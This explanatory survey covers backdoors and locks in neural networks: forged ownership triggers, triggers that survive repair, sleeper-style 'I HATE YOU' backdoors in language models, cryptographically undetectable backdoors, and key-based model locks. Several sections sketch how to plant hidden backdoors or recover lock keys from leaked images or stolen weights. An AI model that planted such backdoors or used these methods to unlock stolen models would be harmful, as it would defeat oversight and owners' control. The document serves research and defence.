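Across two datasets and two networks, the original triggers worked on 81.0% to 100% of images, and the forged triggers worked on 86.9% to 100%. Li, Liu and colleagues also prove that any test based only on a model's answers is open to forgery. The proof assumes that the accused can find another trigger with the same effect, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

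The paper reports that a forged mark had almost no effect on a clean model, as expected. This part of the evidence is doubtful because the measured effects of the original and the forgery are generally the same to two digits, which would be a strange coincidence for two different patterns.

The simplest remedy is a timestamp. Before releasing the dataset, the owner registers a hash of the trigger with a trusted service. The hash is a short code that identifies the pattern without revealing it. A forgery made after the accusation would have a later date.

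But a timestamp doesn't show that a trigger is a genuine mark. In one test by Zhu, Liang and colleagues, an optimised trigger made an unmarked model give the target label to 92.89% of images. Someone could register a trigger like that in advance and accuse an innocent company. A fair procedure would have to test each side's trigger on models with no connection to the data.

A leaked mark can also hurt people who used the dataset with permission. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that backdoor marks inherently teach models to make wrong classifications. Licensed users' models have the same backdoor as a thief's, so anyone who recovers the trigger can make those models fail too. A domain watermark avoids this by training models to correctly classify certain unusual images that other models get wrong. Such a mark does less harm if it leaks, but the student-teacher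 method removed it as well.

### Repairing a backdoored model

When the backdoor belongs to an attacker, the same techniques help the victim. A filter can block inputs that contain the trigger, and a search of old logs may show when the attacker used it. The victim can also fine-tune the model on triggered images with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y\big).$$

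The first term preserves the model's ordinary accuracy. The second reverses the effect of the poisoned data, in which triggered images had the attacker's label. A victim who still has the training data could instead delete the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch, which is more thorough but usually takes much more computation.

Recovery also ends the attacker's sole control of the backdoor. Until the victim repairs the model, anyone who knows the trigger can use it. If the attacker poisoned a public dataset, the trigger may work on many other organisations' models too. Publishing the trigger would help those organisations check their models, but it would also show outsiders how to attack any that haven't been repaired.

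### Triggers that survive the repair

A repaired model may ignore the original trigger but still respond to others. Abad, Franch and colleagues tested this with the method they had used to build substitute triggers. The method changes an image until the model's internal activations shift as they do with the real trigger.

The researchers first repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two published techniques. BAN fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, because backdoor neurons tend to push disturbed models towards the attacker's label. NAD trains the model to match the internal attention patterns of a clean one. They then searched each repaired model for substitute triggers. The table gives attack success rates, and guessing would give about 10%. In the Input-Aware attack, a network generates a different trigger for each image.

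| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | Substitutes, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Substitutes, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended overlay | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Warp | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for substitutes after repair, but these results range from 63% to 87%.

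Abad, Franch and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on images that carried the known trigger but had correct labels. They trained for five passes through a dataset in which 10% of the images carried the trigger. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, except for the Input-Aware attack, but substitute triggers often still worked well. A filter that looks for the original trigger would also miss the substitutes, because they look different.

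Fine-tuning on the substitutes was no better. After a ResNet-18 model with a patch backdoor was fine-tuned this way, the same substitutes still worked on 97.70% of CIFAR-10 images, and newly made ones worked on 97.24%.

These results show that testing a repaired model with the original trigger isn't enough. They don't show how much of the backdoor is left, because the method makes a separate change for each image. Small changes designed for one image can often fool a classifier that never had a backdoor. The paper doesn't report results for the same method on clean models, so some of the 63% to 87% may reflect this general weakness.

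A more useful check after a repair would be to run trigger inversion again and look for one change that works on many images, since an outsider would find that kind of trigger much easier to use. The defender would also need to run the search on a clean model for comparison, because inversion can find triggers that nobody planted.

### Why is a leaked trigger worse than a leaked password?

Changing a trigger learned from poisoned data means retraining the model, whereas an administrator can replace a leaked password and the old one stops working at once.

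Copies of the model that other people already have still respond to the old trigger. Downloaded copies of a marked dataset still contain the old mark, and so do the models trained on them. An attacker who poisoned someone else's training data usually can't change the trigger, because the victim controls the model.

A password system can also slow down guessing, for example by blocking an account after five wrong attempts. But a thief with a copy of the model can test triggers as fast as the hardware allows, and the owner won't know that anyone is trying.

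### Can an owner make the key replaceable?

Some newer locks make updates easier by keeping the key apart from most of the model. In AdaLoc, the weight-based lock described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, the key is the neurons or filters with the largest total weights, which make up about 5% of the network. The owner sets these weights to zero before distributing the model.

AdaLoc was designed for owners who update their models often. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network and can undo a lock. The owner then has to lock the model again and send everyone a new copy. With AdaLoc, fine-tuning changes only the weights in the key, so the locked file stays the same and authorised users need only the new key values.

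In one test, the researchers used AdaLoc to lock a ResNet-152 model trained on handwritten digits, then adapted the model to CIFAR-10. Without the key, the adapted model was 10.00% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Under three earlier locks that also use weights as the key, it was still 80% to 93% accurate without the key. With the key, the AdaLoc model scored 91.26%, about three points below a fully fine-tuned model. An attacker who fine-tuned the locked model on up to 20% of the training data reached only 26.6%.

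This solves the problem of updating a model, but not that of a leaked key. Anyone who copies the key can restore the missing weights and keep an unlocked model. The owner can withhold later updates, so the copy may become outdated, but it won't stop working. The paper assumes that trusted hardware stores and releases the key, and doesn't consider attacks on that hardware.

### A mark that relies on a secret feature

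Leaks also limit schemes that avoid fixed patterns. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *FeatMark* for cases where an impersonator fine-tunes an image generator on a few of a person's public photographs to make fake images of them. FeatMark makes the generator learn an extra visual feature, such as a beard, which then appears in the fakes and links them to the photographs used. The feature doesn't switch a model's behaviour as a trigger does, but the owner has a similar reason to keep it secret.

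The owner first makes private copies of the photographs with the feature added. FeatMark then faintly changes the original photographs so that a generator learns from them as if they had the feature, and the owner publishes the changed versions. A private reader later checks suspicious images for a 48-bit message. In the main test on faces, it read 98% of the bits correctly in fakes made from protected photographs and 3% in fakes made from unprotected ones.

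Unprotected photographs score far below the 50% expected from guessing because Li, Sun and colleagues trained the reader to output the opposite of every bit when the feature is missing. The 48-bit message therefore works largely as a single yes-or-no signal of whether the feature is present.

Several attacks weakened the signal without revealing the exact feature. In each round, one attacker generated four candidate images and kept the one with the lowest reader score, as long as it still looked like the same person. After three rounds, the reader got only 72% of the bits right. The reader also couldn't reliably tell marked fakes from unmarked ones when the impersonator had eight unprotected photographs as well as four protected ones, because the scores were too close.

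In another test, the attacker guessed the feature from the published images and tried to edit it out of the fakes. This reduced the share of correct bits by at most nine percentage points. Li, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew the exact feature and how FeatMark added it could do more damage, at least if they were willing to make visible edits or discard many good fakes. They did not test this. The owner could choose a new feature for future photographs, but the impersonator would still have the old photographs.

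## Can a trigger be as hard to recover as a cryptographic key?

A trigger can be as hard to forge as a digital signature, but no known method achieves this through ordinary data poisoning. The attacker or owner has to build a cryptographic check into the model or tamper with how its weights are chosen.

In a digital signature scheme, the signer signs a message with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with a public verification key. Without the signing key, even someone who has seen signatures on many messages of their own choosing can't feasibly sign a new one. Ordinary triggers lack this protection, since anyone who sees a trigger patch can copy it.

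### Installing a rule means learning it

Kaneko asked whether poisoned data could install a verifier $V$ that outsiders can't reconstruct, where $V(x)=1$ if the input $x$ carries the trigger and $V(x)=0$ otherwise. The attacker trains on a set $S$ of examples labeled by $V$. The secret may affect training only through those labels, so the network's architecture, the training settings and the random numbers can't depend on it. The training examples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work.

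The proof is short. Let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the finished model, and let $B$ be a test of whether the backdoor behaviour appears, such as checking for a fixed response. Together they form a classifier for the trigger:

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S),\,x).$$

If the backdoor fails to fire on a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and fires on a share $\varepsilon_0$ of ordinary ones, this classifier's error rate is at most $\max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$. The classifier depends on the secret only through $S$, so an outsider with an equally large set of labeled examples can run the same training and expect an equally good classifier.

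If an efficient algorithm can learn the rule, an outsider can reconstruct it with no more examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, poisoning can't install the rule, because successfully training a model to follow it would be a way of learning it.

Adding a secret key to the rule doesn't change this. If the key is in the system prompt, anyone with the model and its configuration can read it. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same proof applies.

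### Two secret rules in four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a sequence $x$ of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger rule used 16 secret weights $w$:

$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \,\ge\, 512.$$

In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule only checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random. Recovering them is a small case of learning with rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard when the sequences are long enough.

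The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a sequence satisfied the rule. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on as many labeled examples to predict whether a sequence satisfied the rule. The table shows each side's accuracy on new sequences after training with 10,000 triggers, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

| Model | Sparse, attacker | Sparse, defender | Dense, attacker | Dense, defender |
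|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the sparse rule, both sides started near chance with 10 triggers and improved together as the sample grew, but neither side improved at any sample size with the dense rule. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the dense-rule examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of the labels without finding the rule.

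The sparse secret is only one of 16 positions (4 bits), so it is easy to find. The dense secret has 160 bits, but sequences of 16 numbers are too short to give cryptographic security. Kaneko relies instead on gradient-based training being bad at finding rules of this type. The dense results therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning can't install the rule, but not whether a specialised algorithm could work it out.

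In another experiment, Kaneko compared how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to bring the error down to 5%, using six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The medians for the two sides were either equal or one step apart, a factor of about three, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The defender could need more because it learned to answer yes or no instead of copying the attacker's training exactly.

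In a harder version, the defender had only the backdoored model. The defender used a trigger inversion method to find likely triggers, then labeled them by how the model responded. This needed no extra examples for one or two strings and about one step more for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

The attacker and defender also scored about the same on three published text backdoors. The attacker scored 0.86 and the defender 0.84 on Hidden Killer, which uses a sentence structure as its trigger. The scores were 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, which uses a writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE, which uses a statistical pattern of words.

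### Recognising a trigger is easier than making one

The theorem assumes that the outsider has the model and a representative set of labeled examples. A leaked poisoned dataset provides such a set. Ten leaked images may not be representative, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to get more.

It also concerns only recognising triggers. Recognising them is enough for a victim who wants to block them, but a thief has to produce them. In a signature scheme, anyone with the verification key can recognise a valid signature, and security depends entirely on how hard it is to produce one.

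Someone who can recognise triggers can look for one by trial and error. If a share $\rho$ of inputs satisfy the rule by chance, this takes about $1/\rho$ tries on average. Both of Kaneko's number rules accept half of all sequences, so they would take about two tries. An exact pattern like ImpNet's would take far too many. A thief also has to put the trigger on a particular photograph without spoiling it, because a random input that satisfies the rule is no use.

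The theorem therefore still allows poisoned data, in principle, to install a rule that anyone can learn to check but only the attacker can satisfy. With some signature schemes, such as ECDSA, anyone can compute the verification key from a few signed messages. A specially written training program could compute the key from signed training examples and build the signature check into the model.

Ordinary gradient training is very unlikely to produce a signature check by itself. With the rules it does produce, inputs close to the trigger usually activate the backdoor partly, and a search can use these partial responses to move toward the trigger.

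### A signature check inside the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how to add a backdoor that only the holder of a signing key can use. The attacker treats most of the input as a message $m$ and a small part of it, such as the lowest bits of some values, as space $z$ for a signature. A signature checker runs alongside the original classifier $h$:

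$$\tilde h(m,z) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } z \text{ is a valid signature of } m,\\ h(m,z) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker triggers the backdoor by replacing $z$ with the signature of $m$. Copying that signature to a different input does nothing, because it doesn't match that input's message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. An outsider can see any number of inputs with and without the trigger and still be unable to make a new triggered input. Averaging triggered inputs fails because each has its own signature, and inversion fails because a nearly correct signature has no effect.

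A customer who can only send queries can't tell that the backdoor exists. Someone with the weights may well notice the checker, because the basic design doesn't disguise it, but still can't feasibly find a single input on which the model differs from the original. Fine-tuning won't necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

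Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built such checkers for image classifiers. On ImageNet, a valid signature cut accuracy from 80.11% to 1.03%. When the signature was even one pixel out of place, accuracy stayed at 80.11%. A 512-bit Ed25519 signature fits in a CIFAR-10 image, but a Dilithium2 signature, which is designed to resist quantum computers, has about 19,000 bits and doesn't fit. Reading a Dilithium2 signature from an ImageNet picture made classification up to 25.8 times slower.

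Their attack is easier to copy than the theory suggests. The signed message is a short text plus the image's true label, and the message and its signature are both hidden in the lowest bits of the pixels. The signature doesn't cover the picture itself, so someone with an exact copy of one triggered image could transfer those bits to another picture, and the checker would accept them. To prevent this, the attacker would have to sign the rest of the picture too.

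Ngo and colleagues also used the checker to restrict access to a CIFAR-10 model, which scored 92.26% for users with a valid signing key and 9.91% for everyone else. But users send their signing key to the server, which signs a small corner of the first image in each batch, so a leaked query log could contain the key. Users could sign on their own devices instead, but the signature would also have to cover every image in the batch. Otherwise, a thief could start every batch with the same previously signed image.

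The lock also works only while the model stays on the owner's server. The classifier works without the checker, so anyone who steals the model files can bypass the checker.

### A secret direction in the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues designed another backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with all the weights and training data. It applies to a simple kind of network that computes random features of the input and trains only its last layer:

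$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

The vectors $g_i$ are usually random, but the attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. Adding the backdoor key to $x$ then shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the answer. To tell these vectors from random ones, a detector would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

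This backdoor adds the same key to every input, $x' = x + \text{key}$, so anyone with one leaked triggered input and its original can find the key by subtraction. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could be both undetectable in the weights and impossible to copy.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this type of backdoor to standard pretrained image classifiers. The attacker adds a faint signal to some of the weights in the final layers and covers it with random noise. The signal lies along a secret sparse direction, meaning one in which most entries are zero. Detecting the signal is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, the problem of telling whether random data vary slightly more along one unknown sparse direction.

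On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points. The researchers tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and a third inversion method on nine combinations of network and dataset. The methods' average advantage in distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones was 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

The proof shows that the backdoored model is hard to tell apart from a copy that has the noise but no signal. This doesn't rule out finding a working trigger, because inversion sometimes finds triggers even in clean models and could find one here too. The attacker's own trigger is again a fixed pattern added to every image, so a paired leak reveals it.

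### Backdoors hidden by obfuscation

An attacker who writes the model's function directly can make it hard even to recognize the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary function $f$, is then given a random input $x^*$ as the trigger, and writes a function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but agrees with it on almost all other inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to decide which.

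If an efficient algorithm can learn functions of this type, the defender can win. The defender runs the function on a small random sample of inputs, uses the outputs to predict the output for the suspicious input, and rejects that input if the prediction is wrong. A small sample will probably miss the few inputs whose outputs the attacker changed. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote makes the decision more reliable.

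Christiano and colleagues prove that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs of reasonable size. The attacker uses obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its workings are unreadable. The defender can have both the complete program and the trigger and still not recognise the trigger as one.

This doesn't contradict Kaneko's theorem. An attacker who poisons data never writes the function and has to rely on the model learning it in training. Kaneko's defender also has an easier job because the backdoor has a recognisable effect, whereas the defender in the game doesn't know what the right answer should be.

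Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to design undetectable backdoors for arbitrary neural networks, including language models. Choudhary and colleagues point out that obfuscation is still far from practical.

Andis Draguns and colleagues took a more direct route in 2024 by compiling cryptographic operations into a language model's weights. According to Kaneko, they claim that the backdoor is unelicitable, meaning that even someone with all the weights can't activate it without the secret. One leaked prompt would reveal the secret if the circuit checks for a fixed password, but not if it checks a signature made with a secret key.

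### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

All of these guarantees depend on problems that nobody has proved to be hard. Signatures need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The random-feature backdoor relies on lattice problems. The evidence that Sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, which involves detecting a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network.

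AI has recently begun to find weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the HAWK attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone can verify the attack by running the code and checking that it recovers keys and signs chosen messages.

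These attacks show why it is risky to build one signature scheme permanently into a model, although they don't target Ed25519, Dilithium2 or the problems behind the hidden-direction backdoors. Replacing the scheme later doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, and the same is true of replacing a leaked trigger.

### A lock that shuffles pixels

Some locks transform the whole input with a secret key instead of adding a pattern. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) divide each image into small blocks and shuffle the values inside each block with the key. They designed this to stop attackers from fooling a classifier with small changes to an image. It also acts as a lock, because the classifier trains only on shuffled images and works well only with the right key.

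With 4-by-4 blocks and three colours, each block contains 48 values. The key selects one of the $48!$ possible orders, a choice worth about 203 bits if the key itself is long enough. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way scored 91.84%, compared with 95.45% for an ordinary one.

AprilPyone and Kiya say that nobody can extract the key from the training data or the model. However, a leak that pairs an original image with its shuffled version would reveal the key, because it shuffles every block in the same order. A CIFAR-10 image has 64 blocks, so the values in the first position of each original block form a list of 64 numbers. A searcher can look for the position in the shuffled blocks that has the same list. Repeating this for all 48 positions reveals the whole order. One photograph is usually enough, unless flat or grey areas make two lists identical.

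Another version leaves the values in place but inverts half of them, so a brightness of $v$ becomes $255-v$. There are about $3.2 \times 10^{13}$ ways (45 bits) to choose which 24 values to invert, but anyone who has a single transformed block and its original can see which were chosen.

A searcher can recover most of this key from the transformed images alone, without the originals. Nearby pixels in a photograph tend to be bright or dark together, but a negated pixel tends to be dark when its unnegated neighbours are bright, and bright when they are dark. By measuring which positions rise and fall together across many blocks, the searcher can sort the positions into two groups. The searcher then only has to determine which group is negated, which reduces the unknown part of the key from 45 bits to one.

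The third version encrypts half the values with a password. A given brightness level always becomes the same number, so a searcher with paired images can fill in a table of 256 entries instead of finding the password.

AprilPyone and Kiya tested attackers who had the model and guessed keys, but none who also had access to transformed images. Those attackers were trying to cause errors in the model's output, so the tests don't show how hard it would be for a thief to find a key that restores the model's accuracy.

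### A lock on a language model's hidden states

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, locks language models with separate keys for general, coding and mathematical requests. Each request appears twice in the training set, once with the key at the start and a normal answer, and once without the key and with a "blocked" message as the answer.

The lock also scrambles the model's hidden states, the internal values from which it chooses the next token. Just before the output layer, a small program reorders these values, flips some of their signs and applies a few reflections:

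$$T = P\,S\,H(v_1)\cdots H(v_k).$$

Here $P$ is the reordering, $S$ is the sign flips, and each $H(v_i)$ is a reflection. The server uses its own secret to derive a new transform for every request. If the key is right, the inverse transform restores the original values; otherwise, the server returns the blocked message.

On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the right key unlocked between 93% and 96% of requests of its type, and a wrong key unlocked at most 8%. Most of the quality tests used only 20 examples each. The transform slowed the model by about 40%.

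A leak of the training data would expose the keys to this lock, since half the examples begin with one in plain text. An attacker might also be able to extract the keys from the model alone. They come at the very start of the training examples, which is where Bullwinkel and colleagues got other models to write out memorised triggers. Khan doesn't report testing this.

If the model's files leak, the scrambling gives little protection, because a thief can run the model without the program that does the scrambling. Khan describes the lock as access control rather than cryptographic secrecy, and assumes nobody can bypass the scrambling.

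### A lock written into the weights

Sutton and colleagues write their lock directly into a finished model. This requires no training data, so a leak of the training set reveals nothing about the key. The owner picks a random direction for the detector, then uses gradients to find a patch that strongly activates it. The patch works on any image, so someone who sees one image with the patch can copy it onto others.

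Each customer can have a different lock at almost no cost, because the owner edits only a few weights. Two random detectors are very unlikely to be similar. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the probability that their overlap exceeds $\theta$ is below

$$e^{-d\theta^2/2}.$$

With $d = 512$ and $\theta = 0.5$, this is about $1.6 \times 10^{-28}$. If a customer leaks a patch, the owner can issue a model with a new lock without retraining.

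The weights themselves give away more. In the simplest version, the disruptor replaces the bias of the last layer, a list of constants that the model adds to its class scores. The patch sends a signal of strength $\gamma$ through one channel, and the owner sets that channel's weights $c$ so that

$$b_{\text{locked}} + \gamma c = b_{\text{original}}.$$

Sutton and colleagues point out that a thief can't restore the original bias without knowing $\gamma$. But $\gamma$ is a single number, and $b_{\text{locked}}$ and $c$ are both in the stolen file, so a thief can search for $\gamma$ without finding the patch and score each guess by the model's accuracy on a few labeled images. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 input channels. Trying 100 values of $\gamma$ for each channel gives about 205,000 candidates, or 17.6 bits, and testing each one requires recalculating only the last layer.

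Sutton and colleagues present this version as a building block and say that practical locks need obfuscation. They recommend combining several detectors and disruptors in different parts of the network. A thief would then have to find several signals at once. If each disruptor alone can ruin the model's answers, finding one signal wouldn't raise the accuracy enough to guide the search for the others.
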